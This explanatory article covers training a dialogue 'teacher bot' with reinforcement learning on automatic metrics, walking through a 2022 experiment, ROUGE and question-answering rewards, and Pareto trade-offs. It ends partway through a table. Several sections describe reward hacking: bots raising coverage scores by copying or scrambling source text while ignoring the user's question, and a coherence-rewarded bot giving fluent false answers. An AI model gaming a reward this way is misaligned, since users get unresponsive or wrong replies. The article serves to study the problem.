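# Fine-tuning a dialogue model against one automatic metric at a time: gains in coverage and losses in coherence

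## What coverage, coherence and readability mean, and how a model is trained on a score

A dialogue model is a system, such as a chatbot, that answers a user turn by turn. Fine-tuning one against an automatic metric means training it further so that its replies get a higher score from a computer program. The program replaces a human judge because training uses many thousands of replies, too many for a person to grade. Researchers have trained captioning, summarising and translation systems in the same way. The chosen score usually goes up, but the text may not get better, especially when the score measures one quality and the user wants several.

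In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) built a "teacher bot" that has to convey a short passage, such as an encyclopedia entry or the opening of a news story, to a user who has not read it. The bot starts the conversation, and the user replies with a question or remark. In the tests, the bot then had two more turns to convey the rest of the passage.

Coverage is how much of the source text's information the bot's replies convey. Coherence is how well a reply answers and follows what the user has just said, though in work on summaries the word usually refers to how well the sentences of a single text fit together. Readability is how easy the text is to read and how free it is of errors in grammar and sense. Cai and colleagues recruited human raters to grade coherence and readability from 1 to 3. For readability, 3 meant no errors, 2 meant one or two, and 1 meant more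 than two errors or nonsense.

An invented passage of three sentences and twenty words shows how the qualities come apart:

> The Marden lighthouse opened in 1871. Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902. A storm destroyed the tower in 1938.

Suppose the bot opens with the first sentence and the user asks what the lamp burned. Here are three possible replies:

- "The keepers burned whale oil." This answers the question and reads well, but conveys only one small fact.
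- "A storm destroyed the tower in 1938." This reads just as well and conveys something new, and it ignores the question.
- "1902 until oil whale lamp storm tower destroyed." This touches on both of the remaining sentences and is close to unreadable.

A bot that recited the passage in order, whatever the user typed, would have perfect coverage and readability, but its replies would be coherent only by chance. A bot that responded to every question by politely asking about the user's interest in the topic might seem coherent, but it would cover none of the passage.

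### ROUGE-1: counting shared words

The most common automatic measure of coverage is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

ROUGE-1 has three parts. Precision is the fraction of the reply's words that also occur in the source. Recall is the fraction of the source's words that also occur in the reply. F1 combines the two:

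F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the reply "The keepers burned whale oil," four of the five words occur in the passage ("keepers" does not), so precision is 4/5, or 0.8. The passage has twenty words, so recall is 4/20, or 0.2. F1 is 0.32. A word that occurs twice in the reply counts twice only if it also occurs at least twice in the passage.

When Cai and colleagues turned this into a training signal, they scored what each new reply added:

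coverage reward = ROUGE-1 F1 (conversation with the new reply) − ROUGE-1 F1 (conversation before it)

The opening sentence alone has an F1 of 0.462 against the passage. The candidate replies score as follows when only the bot's words are counted, with a plain repetition of the opening sentence added for comparison.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 on its own | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
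| The keepers burned whale oil. | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.184 |
| A storm destroyed the tower in 1938. | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.519 | 0.326 |
| 1902 until oil whale lamp storm tower destroyed. | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.362 |
| The Marden lighthouse opened in 1871. | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.462 | 0.038 |

Because the earlier score is subtracted, repetition scores almost nothing, as intended. But the reply that answered the user scores well below the one that ignored the question, because the formula doesn't include the user's question. The scrambled reply scores highest because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2 would fix this by giving the scrambled reply a score of zero, since none of its pairs of neighbouring words appear together in the same order in the passage. The storm sentence, copied word for word, would still have perfect precision under ROUGE-2.

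### Question-answering overlap: testing what a reader could learn

Counting words is a crude test of information. A second kind of coverage score measures whether someone who had only the bot's text could answer questions about the source. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, made such questions by deleting names from a human-written summary. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made the questions from the source article, so they needed no human summary and could train on any raw text. Cai and colleagues applied this version to dialogue, scoring the conversation instead of a summary.

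It works in this order:

1. A program finds the named entities in the source (people, places, organisations, dates) and blanks out one at a time. Each blank makes a question, such as "A storm destroyed the tower in ____."
2. A question-answering system receives the question and the bot's text, never the source, and picks the words in that text that best fill the gap.
3. The program compares this answer with the deleted entity, and averages the result over all the questions.

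Suppose the program marks four entities in the lighthouse passage: Marden, 1871, 1902 and 1938. The opening sentence and the storm reply together contain three of them, so a competent system fills those three gaps correctly. It gets the date wrong in "Its lamp burned whale oil until ____", and the average is 0.75. The opening sentence and the keepers reply together contain two of the four, for an average of 0.5, which is what the opening sentence would have scored alone. The keepers reply is the only one that helped the user, but it adds nothing to the score because "whale oil" is not a named entity and no question covers it.

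Longer answers can earn partial credit. Eyal and colleagues give an example question about whose goal secured all three points in a football match. The answer is "Aaron Ramsey". If the system returns only "Ramsey", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. ROUGE-1 applies the same formula to whole texts. The convention comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a large collection of reading questions, whose scoring rules also ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

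Scialom and colleagues added a second score for each question, the probability the system assigns to the true answer, whichever answer it ranks first. They call this the system's confidence. If the system assigns 0.6 to 1871 and 0.3 to 1938, and 1938 is right, the F1 is 0 and the confidence score is 0.3.

Scores tend to be low in practice. In the code accompanying Scialom's *SummaQA* paper, a one-sentence summary of a four-sentence article on the 2016 Super Bowl gets an F1 of 0.198 and a confidence of 0.104. The string "what what hello hi" gets 0 and 0.007. The scores are useful for comparing texts but mean little on their own.

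This score is harder to inflate than ROUGE-1. Eyal and colleagues observed that cramming a summary with names lowers accuracy, because the question-answering system has more wrong candidates to choose from. The system was also trained on ordinary prose, so garbled text should score lower, although the score correlates only modestly with human readability ratings.

### Training on the score

A dialogue model is normally trained on human conversations by adjusting its weights so that each next word of the human reply becomes more probable. This method doesn't work directly for a score like ROUGE, which is a count that can be computed only once the reply is complete. A tiny change in the weights changes the model's word probabilities smoothly, but the count for a given reply either stays the same or jumps, so there is no slope for the method to follow.

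Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial. The model produces replies, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The number that training tries to raise is called the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, proposed judging which outputs are better by comparing the model with itself. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, describes how the method became popular for text generation, with ROUGE as the usual target in summarisation. Both Scialom and Cai used the method.

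At each turn the model produces two replies. It samples one, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities. It builds the other greedily, taking the single most probable word at every step. The program scores both. If the sampled reply scored higher, training makes it more probable; if it scored lower, training makes it less probable. For one turn, the quantity that training minimises is:

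loss = −(R(sampled) − R(greedy)) × Σ log p(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁, conversation, passage)

R is the reward, w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the sampled reply, and p is the probability the model gave each word. The sum is the log-probability of the whole reply.

In the lighthouse conversation, suppose the greedy reply is the one about the keepers, with a coverage reward of 0.184, and the model samples the one about the storm, with a reward of 0.326. The difference is about +0.14. The loss is the sampled reply's log-probability multiplied by minus this difference, so reducing the loss raises the log-probability. After this step the model is slightly more likely to respond to a question about the lamp with a statement about a storm. Over thousands of passages, storm-like replies can become the greedy choice. The difference is then negative for a sampled reply that answers the question, and training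 makes that reply less likely.

The difference in reward weights every word of the reply equally. It doesn't show which words produced the score, or whether they did so by making the reply informative.

Subtracting the greedy reply's score is meant to reduce noise. ROUGE is never negative, so if the raw score were the weight, training would raise the probability of every sampled reply that shared a word with the passage, even the poor ones. Good replies would gain on poor ones only because their weights were larger. Rennie and colleagues show that subtracting any number that does not depend on the sampled words leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1, and a constant multiplied by that fixed total contributes nothing to the update.

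Most current systems instead generate a group of replies to the same prompt and compare each reply's score with the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a mathematics question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the two right answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. GRPO, the method it describes, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. These calculations don't change how replies are scored, so if the storm reply scores higher than the whale oil reply, training on a group of sixteen will still favour the storm reply, as training on a pair does.

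### Proxies, gaming and trade-offs

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for the quality someone wants. ROUGE-1 is a proxy for coverage, which is itself only part of a good conversation. Gaming a proxy means raising the score without improving that quality, or while harming it; the scrambled reply is a small example. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it more strictly in *Correlated Proxies*. The proxy must correlate with true quality in the behaviour of some starting model, and the model trained on it must end up with lower true quality than that starting model. This definition excludes scores that never tracked quality and training that helped less than hoped.

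Overoptimisation is training on a proxy past the point where true quality starts to fall. The proxy score keeps rising, so the training score alone does not reveal the fall. One way to detect it is to check the model with a held-out metric, a score that researchers never use for training.

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's:

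KL = Σ p_new(x) × log( p_new(x) / p_old(x) )

If the original model gave two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities have not changed, it is 0. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the most popular safeguard as of 2026 in training on human preferences, though many developers of reasoning models have switched it off.

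When there are two goals, the simplest approach is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results into a single reward. The Pareto front describes the trade-offs that any choice of weights faces. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the front as all the models that no other model dominates. For example, suppose three bots have coverage and coherence scores of (0.7, 0.5), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.5). The first two both dominate the third. The first has better coverage and the second has better coherence, so somebody has to decide which to prefer.

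Suppose a bot has higher coverage and lower coherence after training. Both the storm reply and the scrambled reply fit that description. The storm reply gives the user new information but ignores a question. The scrambled reply gets its coverage score only because the program ignores word order, and a model whose language had broken down in training might produce something similar. The two scores alone do not show whether the bot now gives more information or its language has broken down.

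## The 2022 experiment that rewarded coverage and coherence separately

To test the effect of a coverage reward, Cai and colleagues trained three copies of one teacher bot. One was rewarded for coverage, one for coherence and one for a mixture of the two. A fourth copy had no reward training and served as the baseline. The researchers presented the results at a computational linguistics conference in Seattle in July 2022.

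The experiment is old, and its model, BART-base, was small, with about 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers chose it over the larger version of BART because the reward training was slow, at about two and a half days on one graphics processor. A year later, Cai, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *PaniniQA*, taught hospital patients about their discharge instructions by prompting GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT instead of training a dialogue model on rewards. Researchers have since gone back to training tutors with simulated students, now using large language models, as in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) and *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which tests the simulated student on a new problem after the lesson. The 2022 experiment is still useful because it changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same.

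### Learning from human conversations

Training began with 18,430 of the 22,311 typed conversations that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected for *Wizard of Wikipedia*. In each one, one crowdworker played a curious "apprentice" and another played a "wizard", who could read Wikipedia paragraphs that the apprentice could not see. Before replying, the wizard clicked the sentence the reply would draw on, or an option for using none. The instructions told wizards to work the text into a relevant and, if possible, entertaining reply rather than parrot it, so the conversations show people trying to be both informative and responsive.

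Cai and colleagues trained two bots on these conversations. The teacher bot learned the wizard's part and was given the right passage, so it did not have to search for one. The student bot learned to reply from the conversation alone, because it stood in for a user who had not read the passage. Both learned from the human replies by supervised training.

The student was a standard BART model, and the teacher was DoHA, a variant that Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation*. BART reads the conversation and the document as one long string. DoHA also reads the conversation separately, and each layer of the part that writes the reply has an extra step that uses only the document. On the Wizard conversations, these changes slightly raised the word overlap between the model's replies and the human ones, from 31.1 to 31.8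 on topics that appeared in training and from 28.2 to 29.0 on new topics.

The baseline bot is the teacher at this stage. Its replies average about 16 words, close to the 16.6 of the human conversations.

### Self-play with a frozen student

The next phase does not need human conversations about news stories or research papers, which are scarce. The teacher and the student chat about a passage, and self-critical training adjusts the teacher based on how its replies score. The student's weights stay frozen, so it cannot learn to ask questions that suit the teacher.

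Cai and colleagues did this with 50,000 Wikipedia passages, the openings of 50,000 news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 22,512 abstracts of AI papers. The passages averaged between 110 and 150 words.

The student was a weak stand-in for a user, particularly on the abstracts. In one conversation, the teacher introduced a method for speeding up question answering, or "QA". The student asked what QA was and then what its basic concepts were, but the abstract contains neither answer. Cai and colleagues said that all the bots did worse on abstracts partly because the student had trouble with such passages.

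They also expected that reinforcement learning alone would produce "inarticulate and even grammatically incorrect utterances". To prevent this, they kept returning to the human conversations during the reward training. The quantity that training minimised was a mixture of two losses:

L = γ × L(reinforcement) + (1 − γ) × L(supervised)

They alternated between the two kinds of training instead of setting γ directly. Each of the 10,000 training steps had one update on a batch of self-play and three updates on batches of human conversation. The updates on human conversation protected all three rewarded bots, so the experiment does not show what a coverage reward would do to a model's language without them.

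It also complicates comparisons with the baseline, which had neither the extra supervised updates nor any training on news or abstracts. The three rewarded bots are easier to compare with each other because they differ only in the reward.

### The two rewards

The coverage reward was the gain in ROUGE-1 F1 from each teacher reply, with a maximum score of 0.5. Cai and colleagues tried counting the student's words as well, but this made little difference because the student seldom added anything from the passage. Giving one reward at the end of the conversation worked less well than rewarding every turn.

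Coherence needed a different kind of score, since counting words can't show whether a reply answers a question. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it. Given the conversation so far and a candidate reply, the classifier outputs a probability that the reply is coherent, and they used that probability as the reward.

The classifier's labels came from the order of replies in the human conversations, without anyone grading them. The reply that a person gave next counted as coherent, and all later replies from the same conversation counted as incoherent.

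Suppose a user asks when the Marden lighthouse opened, and the wizard answers. The user then asks about the lamp, and the wizard replies that it burned whale oil. The method labels the whale oil reply "incoherent" as a response to the first question. This is a sensible negative example because the reply is true and on topic but comes at the wrong moment, which is the mistake a bot makes when it recites a passage. The method also mislabels some replies. If the user had typed "Tell me more", almost any later reply would have been a good response, but the classifier would still have learned to reject it.

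The classifier was right on 82.1% of its test examples, but always answering "incoherent" would have scored 75.8%, because about three-quarters of the examples were constructed to be incoherent. All the examples, coherent or not, were sentences that people had written, and nothing in this training taught the classifier to mark down bad grammar or false statements.

Cai and colleagues compared the Wizard-based classifier with a second one, which gave a reward of 1 to replies that follow from the conversation, 0.2 to neutral replies and 0 to replies that contradict the conversation. Neutral replies received a small reward because remarks like "That's interesting!" fit almost anywhere. They trained a coherence-only bot on each classifier, then scored both bots with a search model that estimates whether a reply is relevant to the user's message. Neither bot had been trained on this model's scores.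 The bot trained on the Wizard-based classifier scored slightly higher on all three kinds of passage (0.578 against 0.561 on Wikipedia, for example), and they kept that classifier for the main experiment.

A weighted sum combined the two rewards:

R = β × R(coverage) + (1 − β) × R(coherence)

Setting β to 1 gives the coverage-only bot and setting it to 0 gives the coherence-only bot. For the combined bot, β was 0.7.

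The lighthouse example shows what the mixture does. The whale oil reply, which answered the user's question, had a coverage reward of 0.184, and the storm reply, which ignored it, had 0.326. Suppose the classifier gives them coherence scores of 0.9 and 0.2:

- whale oil: 0.7 × 0.184 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.40
- storm: 0.7 × 0.326 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.29

The reply that answers the question now wins. Coverage doesn't dominate despite its weight of 0.7, because the two rewards have different ranges. The coherence score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while one reply usually adds only a few tenths to ROUGE-1. Here, a coherence gap of 0.33 is enough to cancel the storm reply's whole advantage in coverage.

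### The results

For the automatic scores, each bot held a three-turn conversation with the student about each of 2,500 test passages. For the human ratings, 24 people chatted with the bots and then took a gap-filling test. The researchers blanked out an important name or other entity in each of five randomly chosen sentences from the passage, and each person tried to fill in the blanks from the conversation.

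Evaluators graded coherence from 1 (the bot does not respond properly) to 3 (it responds coherently). They also gave an overall rating, which started at 3 and lost a point for each of these faults: fewer than two gaps filled, average coherence below 2, average readability below 2.5, and any other serious problem, such as repetition.

| Passages | Bot | ROUGE-1 | Question-answering F1 | Classifier coherence | Gaps filled (%) | Human coherence | Human readability | Human overall | Words per reply |
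|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Baseline | 48.1 | 19.4 | 0.50 | 30.0 | 2.07 | 2.79 | 1.84 | 15.5 |
| | Coverage-only | 74.6 | 34.4 | 0.31 | 45.6 | 1.85 | 2.85 | 2.12 | 28.1 |
| | Coherence-only | 44.9 | 17.2 | 0.81 | 33.1 | 2.42 | 2.81 | 2.34 | 17.1 |
| | Combined | 62.8 | 27.0 | 0.62 | 38.7 | 2.26 | 2.88 | 2.37 | 20.7 |
| News | Baseline | 38.9 | 15.8 | 0.52 | 28.1 | 2.28 | 2.67 | 1.87 | 16.3 |
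| | Coverage-only | 81.5 | 38.5 | 0.25 | 58.6 | 2.14 | 2.79 | 2.37 | 36.1 |
| | Coherence-only | 30.5 | 11.3 | 0.85 | 40.2 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 1.93 | 16.2 |
| | Combined | 65.8 | 30.4 | 0.60 | 52.5 | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.53 | 29.8 |
| Abstracts | Baseline | 36.3 | 5.3 | 0.57 | 30.5 | 1.58 | 2.55 | 1.40 | 15.6 |
| | Coverage-only | 72.6 | 17.6 | 0.27 | 57.5 | 1.73 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 33.6 |
| | Coherence-only | 33.0 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 25.5 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 16.3 |
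| | Combined | 59.7 | 13.8 | 0.77 | 51.8 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 2.09 | 27.4 |

The coverage-only bot conveyed more than the baseline. Its ROUGE-1 score about doubled on news and abstracts, and people filled nearly twice as many gaps after talking to it as after talking to the baseline. Its replies were also about twice as long.

On news, the coverage-only bot scored 81.5 on ROUGE-1 and 78.5 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. Because the two scores are so close, the extra words almost certainly came from copying long stretches of the passage. Scrambled keywords would have scored near zero on ROUGE-2. The coherence-only bot scored 30.5 and 18.6 on the same passages, a much wider gap that is consistent with rewording the text.

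### Copying and paraphrasing

Cai and colleagues printed several replies side by side. In one conversation, the passage was about Concorde and the user asked what the plane was famous for. The coverage-only bot answered, "First flown in 1969, Concorde entered service in 1976 and operated for 27 years." The bot copied this sentence word for word from the passage. It is accurate and easy to read but doesn't answer the question, so it is a real example of the problem in the storm reply.

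The coherence-only bot answered, "Concorde is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04." This has the form of an answer but is wrong, because the speed of sound is Mach 1 and the passage gives Mach 2.04 as Concorde's top speed. The bot had mixed up the two facts while rewording them. The combined bot kept closer to the source and correctly gave the plane "a maximum speed over twice the speed of sound".

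The same thing happened with an abstract about using question-answering rewards to train a summarising system. When asked what the paper proposed, the coverage-only bot copied a sentence about how well the results compared with those of earlier systems. The coherence-only bot reversed the idea, saying the paper proposed using the summariser to answer questions.

Cai and colleagues concluded that the coverage reward encourages copying and the coherence reward encourages rewriting, and that too much weight on coherence leads the bot to misrepresent its source. This is unsurprising, because the classifier wasn't trained to distinguish true replies from false ones and can therefore reward a false answer that has the right form.

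The combined bot had milder versions of both faults. In a self-play conversation about farming in China, the student asked what the farmers grew, which the passage does not mention. The bot replied, "They grow a variety of crops, including chicken, fish, fruits, and vegetables." When the student asked about the basic concepts of question answering, the bot began "Well the basic concepts are that" and then recited a technical detail from the abstract. The opening words make the copied text sound like an answer, so a classifier may well rate the reply highly even though it doesn't explain the basic concepts.

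### Which qualities fell, and where

It would be mostly wrong, or only partly right, to conclude from the experiment that training on ROUGE and question-answering overlap made the bot more informative but less coherent and harder to read.

Cai and colleagues used the two question-answering scores from Scialom and colleagues, F1 and confidence, only to measure the finished bots. Training did not reward question-answering F1, so its rise is better evidence than the rise in ROUGE-1. It is not fully independent evidence, because a bot that copies whole sentences also copies the names and dates that the questions ask for.

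Under the coverage-only reward, human-rated coherence fell from 2.07 to 1.85 on Wikipedia passages and from 2.28 to 2.14 on news, but rose from 1.58 to 1.73 on abstracts. The classifier's coherence score fell steeply on all three. It more than halved on abstracts, even though the people who talked to the bot found it slightly more coherent there.

Two things may explain this. The baseline's replies about abstracts were so poor that an accurate copied sentence may have seemed more responsive by comparison. Evaluators were also lenient when their own message was open-ended. When a user typed "Tell me more about the drug" about a Covid-19 pill, all three rewarded bots' replies seemed coherent, because almost any fact about the drug would do. Copying does less harm in a conversation made up of such requests.

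The coverage-only reward slightly raised readability on all three kinds of passage, and on news and abstracts the coverage-only bot was the most readable of the four. Journalists, encyclopedia editors and researchers had already polished the sentences it copied, so its high readability rating is weak evidence that it could write good sentences itself. The coherence-only bot had to write its own sentences, and its readability was lowest on news (2.48) and abstracts (2.26), below the baseline in both cases. On Wikipedia, the source of its original training conversations, it was about as readable as the baseline.

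When Cai and colleagues describe the coverage-only bot as inferior even to the baseline, they are referring to the automatic coherence scores. Its overall human rating was higher than the baseline's on every kind of passage, for example 2.37 to 1.87 on news. Part of the reason is the scoring rule, which deducts a point when the evaluator can fill fewer than two of the five gaps. The baseline's evaluators filled about one and a half on average, so the baseline must have lost that point often.

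The combined bot had the highest overall rating on all three. On news and abstracts, people also found it more coherent than the bot trained only for coherence. Cai and colleagues think the coverage reward helped by keeping the bot closer to the wording of its source. If so, the two rewards were not simply in conflict, at least on those passages.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The human study was small. Each of the 24 evaluators discussed four passages with all four bots, and each of the 48 passages went to two evaluators. Each bot therefore had 96 conversations, 32 on each kind of passage. At that sample size, the combined bot's lead over the coherence-only bot in the overall Wikipedia rating (2.37 against 2.34) is equivalent to one conversation being rated one point lower.

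The changes in coherence are larger than that but still uncertain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible on a scale from 1 to 3, the difference between two averages of 32 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.18. The coverage-only bot's changes in coherence were −0.22, −0.14 and +0.15, all close to one standard error, and differences of that size often arise by chance. This estimate is rough, and the comparison should be somewhat more precise because the same people judged all four bots on the same passage. Even so, the rise on abstracts and the falls on Wikipedia and news may not be real.

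The evidence for the gain in gaps filled is stronger. Each bot was tested on about 160 gaps for each kind of passage. On Wikipedia passages, people filled about 73 of them after talking to the coverage-only bot and 48 after talking to the baseline. The differences on news and abstracts were larger.

Small studies like this one are common. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that the typical human rating study is too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers usually look for. In their example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people only about 30%. When a small study finds a significant difference, it tends to overestimate the size and can get the direction wrong. Cai and colleagues reported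 average human ratings without significance tests.

The evaluators also agreed very little, with an average correlation of 0.16 between two evaluators of the same passage, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), another dialogue study, reported correlations of 0.56 and 0.61 on a similar question, whether a reply was a valid continuation of the conversation. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mehri and Eskenazi's annotators were dialogue researchers who all graded the same fixed replies, after a practice round and a discussion of the instructions. Cai and colleagues' evaluators each typed their own messages and so graded different conversations. The paper gives this as the reason for the low correlation, and it probably explains much of it. Whether the disagreement came from the conversations or from the evaluators' standards, it makes an average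 over 32 conversations less reliable.

A larger study would still have some limits. The evaluators could not see the passage while they chatted, and they did not rate whether the bot's statements were true, so a false but fluent reply like the one about Concorde could earn full marks for coherence. The same person also discussed each passage with four bots in a row, and already knew some of the content by the last chat. Cai and colleagues shuffled the order, which should stop this from favouring any one bot, but the repetition may still have blurred the differences between them.

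The conversations were also short. A bot with two replies left has to fit a lot into each one to cover a passage of more than a hundred words. In a longer conversation, it could answer a narrow question and return to the rest of the passage later, so coverage and coherence might conflict less.

### Four ways to explain the loss

The main comparison varied only β, the balance between the two rewards. All the rewarded bots were trained with the same coverage score and the same share of supervised training, and their qualities were always scored separately. The results therefore fit several explanations of why a bot gets worse in one respect as it improves in another.

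One view is that coverage and coherence compete. A reply that answers a narrow question leaves less room for the rest of the passage, so someone has to choose a balance, as Cai and colleagues did by setting β to 0.7. Another is that the coverage score is at fault. ROUGE-1 doesn't take the user's question into account and rewards copying, so a better measure of what the user learns might not cause the same loss of coherence. A third is that reinforcement learning itself makes a model less fluent, whatever the score, which the three supervised batches in every step were meant to prevent. The fourth is that training should use one overall judgement of the reply, such as which of two replies a person prefers, instead of separate scores.

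## First view: the goals compete, so someone must choose the balance

On the first view, nothing went wrong when the coverage-only bot stopped answering people. Its reward measured only coverage, and training improved coverage while making coherence worse. Because a reply has limited length, adding new facts leaves less room to answer the user.

Some questions cause no conflict. If the user asks what the Marden lighthouse's lamp burned, the bot can copy "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902". This answers the question and earns a coverage reward of 0.326, the same as the sentence about the storm. The conflict appears when the user asks for something the passage does not contain, such as what whale oil is. "It is oil boiled from whale blubber" is a good seven-word answer, but it earns 0.023. The seven words about the storm still earn 0.326, and no seven-word reply can both earn that much and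 answer the question.

Learners often ask questions like the student's question about what question answering was. A human teacher would probably have explained it and left some of the passage uncovered. But a bot with only two replies left gives up a lot of coverage each time it does that.

Cai and colleagues also found that ROUGE gains tended to shrink from one reply to the next. They attribute this partly to the user, whose opening message can draw on any part of the passage, while later messages have to fit the conversation. That is plausible, but the formula would produce a decline anyway. Copying the six-word opening sentence of the lighthouse passage scores 0.462, and copying the next seven words scores only 0.326.

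The bot could ease the conflict by writing longer replies, but only for as long as the user is willing to read them. "It is oil boiled from whale blubber. A storm destroyed the tower in 1938" answers the question and keeps most of the coverage, scoring 0.288 in fourteen words. But the coverage-only bot averaged 36 words per reply on news, or about 108 words over three turns, which is nearly as much reading as the passages themselves, which averaged 130 words.

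### Dominance, weights and the Pareto front

If the goals compete, a developer first needs to know which models are worth considering at all. In symbols, with Vᵢ(a) as the average score of model a on goal i, model a dominates model b if

Vᵢ(a) ≥ Vᵢ(b) for every goal i, and Vⱼ(a) > Vⱼ(b) for at least one goal j

The Pareto front is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. A developer whose model is not on the front can improve one quality without giving up any of another, but once the model is on the front, improving one quality means losing some of another.

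In the same notation, a model's weighted sum is

S(a) = w₁V₁(a) + w₂V₂(a) + … + wₙVₙ(a), with every weight above 0 and the weights adding up to 1

The model with the highest S is always on the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this by contradiction. If some model b dominated the winner, it would score at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Since S multiplies the scores by positive weights and adds them, b would then have a higher S than the winner, which is impossible.

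The proof requires every weight to be positive. The coverage-only bot's reward gave coherence a weight of zero, so it would not have favoured the more coherent of two versions that tied on coverage, though even a tiny positive weight would have been enough to do so.

Each model is a point on a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical one. If w is the weight on coverage and 1 − w the weight on coherence, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a line with a slope of −w/(1 − w). The model with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves up and to the right. At a coverage weight of 0.5 the slope is −1, so the developer will give up one unit of coherence for one of coverage. At 0.75 the slope is −3, so the developer will give up three. Raising the weight on coverage therefore leads to either the same model or one with more coverage and less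 coherence.

### Fronts that curve inward

A straight line can't reach into a dent. Suppose a developer has three bots, with these scores for coverage and coherence:

- a reciting bot, (0.8, 0.2)
- a chatty bot, (0.2, 0.8)
- a balanced bot, (0.45, 0.45)

Neither of the other bots dominates the balanced bot, so it is on the front. But the reciting bot has a higher weighted sum than the balanced bot whenever coverage's weight is above 0.42, and the chatty bot does whenever that weight is below 0.58. At every weight, at least one of them scores higher, so no weighted sum will select the balanced bot. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies the same geometric argument to language models and proposes changing the weights during training to reach the models that fixed weights miss.

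A service could also fill the gap by mixing models, tossing a coin at the start of each conversation to choose between the reciting bot and the chatty one. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced bot on both goals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in general, mixing two policies (ways of choosing what to do next) in some proportion mixes their average rewards in the same proportion. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that, if random choice is acceptable, a developer needs only the models that weighted sums can find and can build the rest of the front by mixing neighbouring models.

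*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives a complementary result. If policies can randomise without restriction, the set of achievable average scores is convex, so every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum. Language models do sample their words at random, but the theorem covers all possible policies, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent the one a developer needs.

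Averages can also hide what happens to each user. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) distinguish the value of the average result from the average value of the results. They describe a commuter with a flexible employer, for whom early days make up for late ones, and another who pays a fine for every late arrival and so needs each journey to go well.

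Someone learning from a teacher bot is more like the second commuter. Suppose a conversation is useful only if coverage and coherence both reach 0.4. The coin toss averages 0.5 on each, but every conversation falls short on one of them, so none is useful. If the balanced bot scores 0.45 on both every time, all its conversations are useful. For users who value a weighted sum of the two scores, the two calculations agree and the coin toss does no harm.

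Other formulas can select the balanced bot directly. The Tchebycheff method measures how far each model falls short of an ideal score on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by that goal's weight, and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of 0.8 on both goals and equal weights, that figure is 0.3 for the reciting and chatty bots and 0.175 for the balanced bot, so the method picks the balanced bot. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take a user's preferences as an input, found a smoothed version of this method the most reliable on strongly dented fronts, though none of its policies were language models. The method also needs an ideal score for each goal, which usually has to be estimated during training.

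### The teacher bots as points on a front

The 2022 teacher bots give a small front to work with. Take ROUGE-1 as a fraction and pair it with the classifier's coherence score. On Wikipedia passages the coherence-only bot is at (0.449, 0.807), the combined bot at (0.628, 0.617) and the coverage-only bot at (0.746, 0.307). None dominates another. The combined bot has the highest weighted sum when two conditions hold:

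- 0.628w + 0.617(1 − w) > 0.449w + 0.807(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.51
- 0.628w + 0.617(1 − w) > 0.746w + 0.307(1 − w), which requires w to be below 0.72

The same calculation for the other passages gives different ranges. The last two columns show how many units of coherence the model loses for each unit of coverage it gains.

| Passages | Coverage weights at which the combined bot wins | Price, coherence-only to combined | Price, combined to coverage-only |
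|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.51 to 0.72 | 1.06 | 2.62 |
| News | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.68 | 2.23 |
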